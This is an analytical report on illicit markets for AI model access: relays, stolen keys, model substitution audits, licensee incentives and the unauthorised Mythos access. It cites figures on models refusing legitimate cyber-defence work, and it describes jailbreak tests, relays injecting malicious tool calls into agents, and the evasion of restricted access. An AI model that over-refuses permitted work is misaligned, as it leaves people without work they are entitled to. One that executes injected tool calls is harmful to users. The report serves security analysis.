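The average underground price of a stolen AI account also more than doubled during 2026, according to Google findings reported by SecurityBrief US. Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026) quotes Google adviser Jamie Collier as saying that criminals pay little for a private person's account but considerably more for a company's. The rise could therefore reflect stronger demand, a larger share of company accounts among those sold, or both.

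### How sellers can charge so little

A seller can offer a large discount without stealing anything, because developers sell the same model in two ways. Programmers who connect their own software pay by the token, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee. The Chinese user on LessWrong estimates that a fully used $200 Claude subscription provides about $4,000 worth of tokens. A relay that split the subscription between customers at 10% of the official token price would take in $400, twice what it paid. Reselling a subscription this way breaches the developer's terms, and the relay loses money if the developer closes the account early in the month.

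Sellers also draw on free credit. Poison Claude openly told customers that it pooled accounts holding promotional credit, such as the $100 that Amazon gives new cloud customers. Okta thinks the operators probably obtained these accounts through fraudulent registration. A similar service, Ecomagent, claimed to use credits meant for start-ups. Qian adds that relays resell other people's unused allowances and exploit discounts for companies and universities.

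Some of the access these sellers offer is stolen. In one case Google investigated, a thief supplying Jet Night used a company's keys to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, leaving the company with a bill of nearly $1 million. Google infers from Jet Night's low price that the seller could profit only by using stolen keys. This inference is weaker evidence than the traced theft, because Poison Claude offered larger discounts and said they came from free credit.

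Stolen access comes partly from infected computers, according to Kirk (2026) in *Inside the underground market for AI access*. Okta analysed data that criminals had taken from 5,871 infected computers and posted on Telegram in August. The data contained thousands of still-valid session tokens (the files that keep a user logged in) for major technology and AI companies, and dozens of working API keys. Stolen payment cards are another source, according to Willison's (2026) summary of Matt Lenhard's investigation of the relay market. Nobody has established what share of relay traffic depends on stolen cards or accounts, and Qian calls the share of fraudulent cards difficult to verify.

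A seller can also profit by giving customers less than they pay for. Researchers have tested for model substitution, where the seller sends a request for Opus to a cheaper model and relabels the answer, and for billing customers for more tokens than they used.

The least certain explanation is that sellers make money from their customers' data. A relay operator can keep every request and answer, and records of a good model solving real programming problems are useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers told Qian's readers that operators use cheap access to attract customers and then profit from the data. Qian says that nobody has verified that operators systematically sell these records.

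She also argues that a relay needs this income to charge as little as 10% of the official price. The subscription arithmetic suggests otherwise, at least for relays that can keep their accounts open. Still, some data is almost certainly sold or shared. US agencies have described Chinese developers collecting model outputs through transfer stations, and collections of Claude's reasoning circulate online without a clear origin. The LessWrong account describes free relays whose users understand that the operators collect data to train models. None of this shows how many paid relays sell data or how much they earn from it.

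### What the CISPA audit tested

The most cited evidence on quality comes from Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security. They checked 2,113 papers with public code from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 21 whose code called a shadow service. They then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, repeating the search with each new address until they found no more. In total, they identified 17 services and 187 papers that used them. Peer-reviewed conferences or journals had accepted 116 of those papers.

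The researchers checked the ownership, legal documents and payment methods of all 17 services. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

The researchers tested quality at only three services, which they call A, E and H. All three were popular, open to the public, and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, the developers the researchers wanted to compare. They tested eight models at each service, making 24 *endpoints* (one model from one seller). They explicitly decline to extend these results to the other 14 services, though Qian mistakes the paper for a quality audit of all 17.

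The largest drop was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly when the researchers bought access from Google, but about 37% through each of the three shadow APIs. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the shadow APIs.

Other models did much better. For 92% to 95% of medical questions, the resold version of OpenAI's GPT‑5 mini matched the official one in whether its answer was right or wrong. On mathematics and science questions, service E's models averaged 2.6 points below the official ones, compared with 6.5 for H's and 9.8 for A's. E's result may be flattering, because E offered several versions of some models, including ones it labelled as degraded or unstable, and the researchers chose those labelled as official.

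### Whether the sellers swapped the models

The researchers used a technique called fingerprinting to identify the model behind each endpoint. They sent each endpoint a set of chosen questions and compared its answers with those of 60 known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. Another three matched the advertised model, but with unusually large differences.

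Some of the mismatches look like straightforward cheating. Service A charged the full official price for GPT‑5, but its answers most resembled those of GLM‑4‑9B, a small open-weight model. Service H's answers to requests for GPT‑4o mini resembled those of Qwen2.5‑7B, another small open-weight model.

A customer with routine questions could easily miss the second swap, but one with hard problems would find the model strangely bad at them. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5‑7B directly, it scored 42.9% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 44.6% for the real GPT‑4o mini. The gap was much wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5‑7B scored 3.3% and GPT‑4o mini scored 14.4%.

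In four of the 11 failures, though, the closest match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model. For example, H's version of GPT‑5 mini most closely matched the full GPT‑5. A seller has little obvious reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for, so the 45.83% figure shouldn't be read as the share of endpoints where the seller substituted something worse. The fingerprinting could have been wrong in some cases, although in a controlled trial it wrongly flagged only 3% of endpoints that served the advertised model.

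Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, so its large drop in accuracy on medical questions isn't evidence of a swap either. The researchers suspect that the sellers supplied the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money, but they couldn't confirm this. The three services' results were nearly identical, which suggests a common cause, perhaps a shared supplier or setting. The 37% score and the failed identity tests, two of the paper's best-known findings, are therefore separate problems.

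A second method compared the overall pattern of each endpoint's answers with the official model's. The difference was statistically significant in 40 of 66 comparisons. This is good evidence that customers often got something different from the official product, but it can't show what they got.

The researchers treat a fingerprint match as evidence of substitution, not proof, and make no claim about the sellers' intentions. An endpoint that passes the fingerprint test might still be running a close imitation, or might change the next day. They ran the tests between September and December 2025, on models that are now old.

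Shadow APIs also may not refuse fewer harmful requests than official ones. The researchers tried several known jailbreaks and scored how harmful the answers were. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google but about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. Results for the other models were mixed. A weaker or restricted model may give less useful answers to harmful questions, as it does to medical ones.

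### A later test of newer models

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (*What the Middleman Delivers*, 2026) tested 20 relays selling GPT‑6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They chose ten that charged less than the official service and ten that charged the same or more. They asked each relay knowledge questions that the real models could answer and cheaper models often couldn't, then compared its answers with fresh ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

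Seven of the ten cheap relays gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten others. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is suggestive but not firm. When the researchers retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a warning flag, so a customer who checked a relay only once could get a misleading result.

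CISPA's researchers, by contrast, found no relationship between price and lost accuracy, and they conclude that paying more offers no protection. Their sample of 24 endpoints at three sellers is too small to support that conclusion. Wu and colleagues' study is better suited to the question because it compares 20 sellers, and it suggests that a very low price is a reason for suspicion. But they didn't choose the sellers at random. All 20 had English-language sites and took cards or PayPal, so the results may not apply to the much larger Chinese market.

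The study also found that the advertised price can be misleading. For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. If a relay takes 70% off the price of each token but adds 4,200 tokens to a request of 2,000, the customer pays 30% of the official rate for 6,200 tokens. That is only 7% less than the developer would charge for the original 2,000.

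The extra tokens might be real, for instance if the relay adds its own instructions to each request. The researchers could see account balances at six relays. All six charged for exactly the usage they reported, including the extra tokens that one of them reported.

### The other risks to a buyer

Someone who buys access through a relay lets its operator read everything they send. For a penetration-testing firm, that could include a client's source code and details of its unfixed flaws. The operator might sell this information, leak it by accident or use it for blackmail. Few operators disclose a legal identity, so the buyer would have trouble finding out whom to sue.

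The danger is greater when the model works as an agent. An agent's answers can include *tool calls*, which tell software on the user's computer to delete a file or run a program, for example. A dishonest relay can insert its own tool calls. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues of 428 such services, which found that nine inserted malicious tool calls and 18 misused login details that passed through them.

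Wu and colleagues found no confirmed malicious insertions in 3,332 answers. This isn't surprising, because at the rate of about 2% that Liu and colleagues found, a sample of 20 relays would contain fewer than one malicious service on average. Wu's team also used simple requests that might not trigger an attack. Four of their relays returned tool calls after the researchers had told the model not to use tools, though none did so in the second round.

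Supply is unreliable too. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, which probably happened because victims had noticed the thefts and cancelled their keys. Developers also suspend accounts they catch reselling. In both cases, the customer may lose access in the middle of a job to a service they have already paid for.

Some sellers supply nothing. Okta contacted one who offered a "created" account with an AI video company for $40 and promised that it would become a paid membership after the free trial. The promise was false, and a well-known criminal forum had already banned the seller for defrauding customers.

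Buyers have developed some defences. Chinese programmers rate relays on forums, and several websites run automatic tests to detect substitutions. These ratings and tests probably help customers avoid the worst sellers, but they can't reveal whether an operator keeps copies of requests, because storing a request doesn't change the answer.

### Who buys

Excluded users probably make up the largest group, because the Chinese market appears to be much bigger than the English-language one. Qian describes customers ranging from students and professors to technology companies. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies majority-owned by businesses based in unsupported regions, wherever those companies operate, so a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore can't buy officially either.

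The Chinese user on LessWrong describes relays as a "lifeline" after Anthropic's efforts to block people like them. Another participant asked whether the user would pay the official price if they could, given that relays are about ten times cheaper. Lifting the regional ban would bring some of these customers back to the sanctioned channel, but nobody has measured how many would stay with the relays for the discount.

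Discount seekers who could buy officially are harder to identify. English-language sites like Poison Claude presumably serve some of them. A configuration error exposed Poison Claude's count of 872 active users, and Ecomagent had fewer than 1,000. Both numbers are tiny compared with the developers' own customer bases, though Okta had found only a fraction of the sellers. Okta didn't learn where the users lived or why they bought. Kirk notes that some customers may not realise they are breaching the developer's terms, because the sites look professional.

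Criminals also buy stolen access because it hides their identity and the victim pays for it. One forum seller offers MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool into which buyers paste stolen keys from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The seller claims it has found 1,072 flaws on 199 machines, which Bitsight couldn't verify. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google now sees groups specialising, some in breaking into companies and others in reselling the access to criminals.

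These criminals are excluded users in a sense, since no developer would knowingly approve them, but the policies that might reduce their purchases are different. A lower official price or a longer list of supported countries might help a researcher in Shanghai, but would make little difference to someone who plans to extort a hospital.

### Whether any licensees buy or sell

None of these investigations reports an approved organisation buying access from a relay. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the researchers mostly examined sellers, could see little about their customers, and weren't looking for licensees.

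In the closest case, people sell what they claim is licensed access. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* describes a discussion in which one user argued that the only stable option was an account with OpenAI's trusted access or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. The user preferred this to a more capable model with stricter safeguards. Several people asked how to get such an account, and one claimed to have already paid someone $500. A seller then advertised accounts at $140 and later raised the price to as much as $600, citing high demand.

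Ordinary AI accounts sell for much less than their official price, but this seller was charging up to $600 for approval that Anthropic grants for free. If the offer was real, some criminals evidently thought that fewer refusals were worth paying for. ReliaQuest, a security company, couldn't establish whether the accounts existed, and demand for them would also attract fraudsters who didn't have any.

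Even a real account wouldn't necessarily mean that a licensee had broken its terms. There are three plausible ways for a seller to get one:

- A licensee sells or lends its own access.
- A thief takes over a licensee's account.
- A dishonest applicant gets approval in order to sell it.

Only the first explanation involves a genuine licensee deliberately diverting access. The second would show poor security, and the third would be a failure of vetting. The forum discussion mentions Claude Fable 5, so it dates from June 2026 or later. Anthropic had approved at least one individual within a day that spring, which makes the third explanation fairly plausible for accounts sold before it tightened the programme in October.

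Key thieves prefer to target the kind of companies that hold licences. Google's investigators found victims in finance, retail, technology and transport. Okta describes an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key. No report identifies any of these victims as a licensee or describes thieves obtaining restricted capabilities. However, a thief with a licensee's key could have obtained them if the developer still accepted keys for licensed work.

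There is one unverified report of licensed accounts for sale, and no reported case of a licensee buying access elsewhere. Whether a licensee would have good reason to buy from a relay depends on how the relay's price, quality and risk compare with those of the licensee's existing licence.

### Open-weight models as a legal substitute

A licensee that wants a lawful alternative can run an open-weight model on its own computers. Larkfield, the hypothetical testing firm, could start the same day instead of waiting weeks for permission to use Claude on client work.

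The main drawback of open-weight models is that in late 2026 the best of them are some months behind the best closed ones. How much this matters depends on the task. Every model that Anthropic tested could write the exploit behind the June export controls, so a licence adds little for work at that level. It adds far more for a job that only the newest models can do, such as finding a subtle flaw in a large program and combining it with several others.

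The lag therefore roughly limits how long any licensed capability stays valuable. If open-weight models are six months behind in exploit writing, a model that is unique today will have a free competitor in about six months. The developer can keep its licence valuable by releasing something better in the meantime, as Anthropic and OpenAI have repeatedly done. But the general lag can be a poor guide to the lag in a specific skill, especially if developers of open-weight models put more effort into programming than into security or biology.

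Criminals already seem willing to accept weaker models in return for control. Bitsight found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on the forums it studied, and that members ranked models by how readily they complied with requests. ReliaQuest also found that many users still wanted the leading closed models for difficult research, but increasingly chose open-weight ones because they were predictable and nobody could cut off access.

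ReliaQuest argues that closed models' safeguards still help if they push criminals towards less capable tools. That benefit shrinks as those tools improve. Forum talk is an imperfect guide to what criminals use, and some of its growth may just reflect the release of better open-weight models, which made everyone discuss them more.

According to the LessWrong account, the most reputable relays charge $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with $4.20 for the open-weight GLM‑5.2, and GLM has a hard time competing. Some ordinary buyers in China evidently think Claude is enough better to pay nearly 80% more for it, even from an unauthorised service that could close at any moment. Relays therefore make both open-weight models and official subscriptions less attractive, since they remove much of the price difference between Claude and the open-weight models.

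CloseRouter's GLM price shows that open-weight models can have an illicit market too. Anyone may run GLM, but few could sell access at a twentieth of its developer's price unless someone else was paying for the computers. The seller might also be supplying a smaller model under the same name.

A security tester whom OpenAI or Anthropic has rejected would usually do better to run an open-weight model than to use a relay. The tester would know which model they were using, would not break any developer's access rules, and could keep details of clients' vulnerabilities on machines their firm controls.

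## What makes a licensee stay with the licensed channel

An approved firm can still get a model in other ways. Larkfield, the hypothetical penetration-testing firm, can use its licence, buy from an unauthorised seller, run an open-weight model, or do all three. There appears to be no published experiment, survey or formal model of how AI licensees choose among these options. The best available guides are economic theory about criminals, manufacturers and franchises, and what developers have offered their licensees so far.

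### The decision rule

Larkfield's monthly gain from its licence is the value of the work the model does, minus the price and the burden. The burden is all the time and trouble the licence causes the firm, such as filling in forms, having legitimate requests blocked and letting Anthropic store session data.

An unauthorised seller usually charges less. But the buyer might not get the advertised model, so Larkfield should multiply the value by the chance that the product is real. It might also get caught, so it should subtract the chance of detection times whatever it would then lose. It stays with the licence if:

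value of licensed use − price − burden > (value of unauthorised use × chance of the real product) − price − (chance of detection × loss if detected)

Suppose Larkfield makes this calculation for one of its nine testers. The numbers below are invented, except for Jet Night's asking price of about $60 for a monthly plan and the CISPA audit's finding that 54% of the shadow-API endpoints it tested matched the model they advertised. Those two figures come from different sellers, so combining them is hypothetical too.

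- Staying: $1,000 − $200 − $100 = $700
- Leaving, before any penalty: ($1,000 × 0.54) − $60 = $480

Larkfield would stay even if nobody checked up on it. If the burden rose to $400, perhaps because the model kept refusing authorised work, staying would be worth only $400, $80 less than leaving. With a 5% chance of detection each month, the threat of a penalty would then keep Larkfield in the channel only if getting caught would lose it more than $1,600, since 5% of $1,600 is $80.

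A tester whom OpenAI has rejected is much easier to deter from the black market if he has a good lawful substitute. Without one, he gains $480 a month from the unauthorised plan, and a 5% chance of detection deters him only if he stands to lose more than $9,600. He has no licence to forfeit, so it is hard to see where a loss that size would come from. If he could instead run an open-weight model worth $450 a month after costs, the unauthorised plan would be only $30 better, and a possible loss of just over $600 would be enough to deter him.

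The results depend heavily on the assumptions. This table changes one assumption at a time and shows how large the monthly burden must be before Larkfield gains by leaving the licensed channel, ignoring penalties.

| Change to the example | Value of leaving | Burden above which leaving pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $480 | $320 |
| Endpoints that matched with unusually large differences count as fakes (42% real) | $360 | $440 |
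| Newer or larger relatives of the advertised model count as real (71% real) | $650 | $150 |
| A fake is worth half as much as the real model | $710 | $90 |
| The seller has only the public version, worth $600 | $264 | $536 |

The shakiest assumption is that a fake is worth nothing. If a substitute model does half the job, Larkfield would come out $10 ahead by leaving, even at the original burden of $100. But a fake could be worse than useless if a tester relied on it and wrongly told a client that a hole was closed.

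The last row probably comes closest to describing most real licensees, because the sellers investigators have examined mostly offer ordinary models. A licensee who bought from them would lose the permissions that made the licence worth having. This is the best reason to expect licensees to avoid relays, and it doesn't require them to be honest or afraid.

The same reasoning doesn't rule out open-weight models, which carry no penalty. Larkfield has already gone through the effort of applying for its licence, so that effort shouldn't affect whether the firm stays. But refusals recur, and a tester might switch to an open-weight model just for the requests that Claude blocks, which would barely change Larkfield's bill.

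The tester and the firm also have different interests. Larkfield pays the $200 and would lose the licence, but the tester has to put up with the refusals. The tester may therefore buy a relay account on a personal card even when the firm is clearly better off staying with the licensed channel.

### How much punishment it takes

The penalty term in the rule comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources in other ways. Offenders differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose, and they needn't have unusual motives.

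On this view, people offend less when conviction is more likely, punishment is heavier, or legal income is better. In the example, cutting Larkfield's burden by $80 has the same effect as a 5% chance of losing $1,600, and it doesn't require Anthropic to catch anyone.

A 20% chance of losing $400 and a 1% chance of losing $8,000 both cost $80 on average, but one may deter a person more than the other. Becker shows that people who dislike risk respond more to the size of the punishment, while people who like risk respond more to the chance of getting caught. Early studies of seven serious crimes in the United States found that the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which under his theory means offenders liked risk. Banks and established security firms are presumably more cautious, so even a small chance of losing a licence might worry them a good deal, though nobody has tested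 this.

Becker also counts the losses a punishment causes everyone else. A fine causes society almost no net loss, because somebody receives the money, whereas imprisonment causes society a greater loss than the prisoner's own. Revoking a licence looks more like imprisonment, because if Anthropic cuts off a hospital's security team, the patients are less safe too. That is a reason to reserve revocation for serious breaches.

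### The licence as a bond

People sometimes keep a promise because breaking it would end a profitable relationship. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when this motive is enough on its own. They imagined a manufacturer that promises high quality but could secretly sell something worse at the same price. No court enforces the promise, and the managers place no value on honesty. If the firm cheats, every customer knows by the next period and stops buying from it any goods whose quality they can't check.

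Even with such well-informed customers, the firm will cheat if the price only just covers its costs, because it has no future profit to lose. Customers have to pay somewhat more than that. The firm then stays honest as long as:

profit from one period of cheating ÷ profit from one honest period < (1 + r) ÷ r

r is the interest rate per period. At 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so the firm would turn down a fraud worth 20 times its normal profit for the period. A modest profit is therefore enough to keep a patient firm honest, provided the profit continues and cheating would end it.

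Klein and Leffler wrote about sellers, whereas a licensee is a buyer. *The economics of franchise contracts* (Klein, 1995) covers a closer case. Franchisees don't naturally take account of the franchisor's profit, so one who skimps on cleaning, for example, may save money while damaging the whole chain. Similarly, when a licensee is careless with its logins, most of the harm falls on other people. Klein argues that contracts deal with the franchise problem by giving franchisees a stream of extra income that they would lose on termination, rather than by trying to specify good performance.

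Suppose again that an open-weight model would be worth $450 a month to Larkfield after costs. The licence is worth $700 a month, so the bond is the $250 difference. If Anthropic would shut the firm out for a year, Larkfield has $3,000 at stake for each tester. One forum seller asked up to $600 for what it said were accounts with licensed access. A firm that could sell an account for $600 should refuse if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 20%.

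This bond disappears quickly when conditions change. If Anthropic let the firm back in after a month, the firm would lose only $250, so a $600 sale would be profitable even if detection were certain. If the burden rose to $400, the licence would be worth less than the open-weight model, and Larkfield's only reason to keep it would be to sell it. Developers who add checks to prevent diversion therefore weaken one of the main reasons not to divert, though the checks may still be worthwhile if they catch enough people.

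Competition also weakens the bond. Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat can't start again in the same industry under another name. But a security firm that Anthropic has removed might still get approval from OpenAI, unless the two companies tell each other which firms they have removed. The bond also shrinks whenever open-weight models catch up with the restricted ones.

### Small fines and unclear threats

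Penalties can also increase the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels (just under $3) for collecting a child ten or more minutes late. Late pick-ups at those six rose from an average of 8 a week to 16 while the fine applied, and averaged almost 19 a week in the month after the centres dropped it. There was no comparable rise at the other four centres.

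One explanation Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that the contract hadn't told parents what would happen if they were late, so they limited how often they were late in case a centre eventually did something serious, such as excluding the child. The fine led parents to believe that $3 was the worst they could expect, and they remembered this after the fine ended.

This wouldn't apply to every penalty. The fine was small, detection was certain, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have worked. Even small fines may not generally have this effect, since people in later survey experiments based on the study said a fine would make them less likely to be late.

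A developer should be cautious about publishing a list of small fines for breaking licence terms. If sharing a login cost $500, a consultancy with an urgent job might pay it. Anthropic's current terms instead let it narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. The uncertainty probably makes licensees more careful, but it also adds to the burden of using the licensed channel, because honest licensees worry about losing access over a misunderstanding.

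### What researchers have modelled instead

The closest formal work concerns the companies that supply AI. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes a licence for AI providers that works like a series of bets. A provider's licence value changes after each test:

new value = old value × (1 + share staked × (test score − threshold))

Noncompliant providers score at or below the threshold on average, so they can't expect to gain by betting. Under the paper's assumptions, the value grows exponentially for compliant providers.

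A developer could borrow this idea by starting licensees with narrow access and widening it as they build a good record, so that the bond grows over time. It would be hard to find a test that measures conduct, because in most months a licensee that had sold a login would probably look the same as one that hadn't.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on a provider's AI and bear some of the costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition between them generally leads the provider to invest more in safety. Audits and fines increase that investment, but they also reduce the profits from adopting AI and so might slow adoption. Developers who audit licensees face a similar trade-off, because every audit adds to the licensee's burden.

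There are no studies of licensees, so most of the evidence on particular incentives comes from prices, programme rules and customers' complaints. These show what developers think customers want, and occasionally what customers have persuaded developers to change.

### A better model at a lower price

The most obvious reason to stay is a capability that nobody else sells. Anthropic reports that the licensed Claude Mythos 5.2 scores 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery, a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. A licensee that expects more improvements like that has a reason to protect its access. But much of what the licence adds is permission to make requests the model would otherwise refuse, and an open-weight model that rarely refuses can compete on that even if it is less capable.

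Exclusive access is also worth less if it might be cut off, as access to Mythos 5 was for at least two weeks under the June export controls. Two weeks without a model worth $1,000 a month costs nearly $500, or about $40 a month spread over a year. A firm could tolerate that if it knew the timing, but losing access during an attack could be disastrous. Developers can also interrupt access by mistake. OpenAI apologised to some Daybreak users for an error that disrupted their access, and warned that reapplying wouldn't guarantee getting it back.

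In April, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, after an initial $100 million in usage credits. Mythos 5.2 costs 68% less, at $8 and $40. That reduction is close to the 70% to 90% discounts that relays offer on ordinary models, although nothing suggests that Anthropic cut the price to compete with them.

OpenAI has offered larger subsidies. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), the company committed $1 billion, mainly for defenders with little money, such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. It wanted them to use the subsidised access within six months. Around 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval when OpenAI announced this in September, so that number doesn't measure the subsidy's effect.

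In the worked example, making the licence free would add $200 a month to the value of staying, the same as removing $200 of burden. It would also strengthen the bond. But free access is tempting to resell, as Poison Claude's use of promotional credits for ordinary models showed. Subsidies are safer when the developer caps each licensee's usage and ties the subsidy to a known organisation.

### Quicker approval and fewer refusals

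Fast approval matters more for getting people into the channel than for keeping them there. At $700 a month, a three-week wait is a one-time cost to Larkfield of roughly $500 per tester. The greater risk is that the firm sets up an open-weight model while it waits and then keeps using it. Some applicants get lower-tier access during the review, which reduces this risk. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days after approval.

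A licensee's own institution can also cause delays. *After the Award* (2026) examines programmes that give researchers free or discounted AI, including 10,000 seats that Anthropic announced for scientific groups. It describes an "authorization gap" between a researcher receiving access and their institution permitting the planned work. A biologist could have an active account and still be waiting for the university's approval, whereas using a personal account with a relay requires no one's approval.

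Refusals are easier to measure. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, in which all the requests were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates of 19.5% for a safety-focused model, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open-source model. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them, and stating that the work was authorised didn't remove the effect.

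If all of a tester's work were equally valuable, the gap between the safety-focused and open-source models would be worth $129 a month in the example. It would be worth more if the safety-focused models blocked the most important tasks, as they may well do in penetration testing. The paper dates from March, before most of the current licences existed, so it is better evidence of why people want a licence than of how well one works. OpenAI's specialised model later completed 95% of the advanced requests in the company's own test, which suggests that a licence can remove most of this burden. OpenAI didn't report whether users of that model then stopped using other models.

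In biology, there are more proposals for licensed access than results from it. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biology questions a model should refuse, recommends opening some restricted material to verified scientists whose institutions oversee them, but keeping the limits on certain high-consequence pathogens and toxins even for those users. Life scientists can now apply for Anthropic's less restricted models through a Life Sciences Verification Program, but Anthropic hasn't published figures on how they use it.

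### Confidentiality

The clearest case of customers changing the terms is data storage. In June, Anthropic began keeping data from business customers' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, so that it could detect stolen logins and attacks spread across several sessions or accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same.

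On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related conversations and sends the company a limited warning signal that doesn't include the prompts or answers. OpenAI now requires customers who use GPT‑6 Cyber without data retention to set it up.

Anthropic revised its 30-day data retention rule on 1 September, after what PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* describes as customer pushback. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many customers, particularly in regulated industries, had found the rule difficult to accept. More than 100 of them helped design its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's software scans the records in the customer's own cloud account for serious misuse and sends any warnings to the customer,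 so Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything. While the system was being prepared, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention.

This is good evidence that confidentiality matters to large customers, though it doesn't show that any of them had left or would have. They were mostly buying the public model. A small testing firm also worries about its clients' secrets but has much less bargaining power, so it may still prefer an open-weight model for confidential jobs.

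The new arrangement can weaken enforcement when a licensee is itself the source of the misuse, because the warning may go to the people responsible. That risk is reasonable with a bank that has a separate compliance department, but not with a firm of three people.

### Legal protection and reputation

A licence could also protect its holder from legal trouble. A developer might promise to cover the cost of certain claims (an indemnity), or a government might promise not to prosecute people who stay within agreed rules (a safe harbour). Anthropic's guide to its Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's guide to Daybreak mention neither protection for licensees. OpenAI's published terms instead require the customer to cover OpenAI's costs for some claims.

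This looks like a missed opportunity, because a firm can't get this kind of protection from a relay or a downloaded model. If Larkfield faced a 1% chance each year of a $60,000 legal bill, cover for it would be worth $50 a month, and more to a firm that couldn't survive the bill. It would give the firm a reason to do its riskiest work through the official account, where there is a record. Cover might make testers careless, but a developer could prevent much of that by covering only work for which the client had given written permission.

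Licensees already advertise their approval, as Cyberhaven (2026), a data-security company, did on its blog in June. Klein and Leffler's theory suggests that such publicity can encourage good conduct. A firm that has spent money advertising its approval can't recover that money if it loses the approval, so it has more to lose by cheating.

This works only if customers find out when a firm loses its licence. Klein and Leffler assumed that they would, but a firm that has lost its licence has good reason to leave the old licence announcement on its website.

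## Detecting leaks and enforcing licence terms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing. A small group of outsiders reportedly started using it the same day. They met in a private Discord channel, where they collected information about unreleased AI models. They had been using Mythos for two weeks when Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April. This is probably the best-documented leak of a licensed AI capability, and no licensee seems to have been responsible for it.

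### The Mythos leak

The group reportedly guessed where Anthropic hosted the model and used the access of a member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A live demonstration is hard to fake, so the access is fairly well established. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems, and said it had no evidence of any effect on its own core systems.

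Other details depend on what the group told Bloomberg. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* repeats the group's claim that members used Mythos only for harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, adds that the group reportedly still had access after the story came out.

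In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic hadn't confirmed how the group got in, whether it had cut them off, or whether they had used the model's offensive skills. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the result of its investigation since. Its September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers the period and describes no malicious hacking with Mythos. That fits the group's account, but the report doesn't show how many outsiders got in, because people who used the model without permission to build websites might not count as malicious.

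Anthropic may have learned of the leak from a journalist. If it did, its monitoring had missed two weeks of unauthorised use of its most restricted model. Software that looks for cyberattacks would have found little to flag in requests to build a simple website. Anthropic would have been more likely to notice if it had regularly compared the accounts using Mythos with a list of authorised users.

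David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was "bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports him. If 2,000 people have access, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. With half as many people, it is still about 63%. Lindner also said China must already have breached Mythos, but his only evidence was how easily this group got in.

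### Four kinds of leak from a licensee

Access can leak from a licensee because the firm sells it, the firm is careless, an employee breaks the firm's rules, or someone steals it. The developer and the licensee can each see different signs of a leak.

| Cause | Signs the developer might see | Signs the licensee might see |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate resale | More use than the staff could produce, at all hours, on unrelated subjects; accounts advertised for sale | Payments from buyers |
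| Careless security | One login active in several places; keys posted in public code | Shared passwords; former staff who still have logins |
| Rogue employee | Very few, since the person, device and hours look normal | Sessions that match no client or project |
| Theft | A sudden change of location, device or type of request | Signs of a break-in; an unexplained bill |

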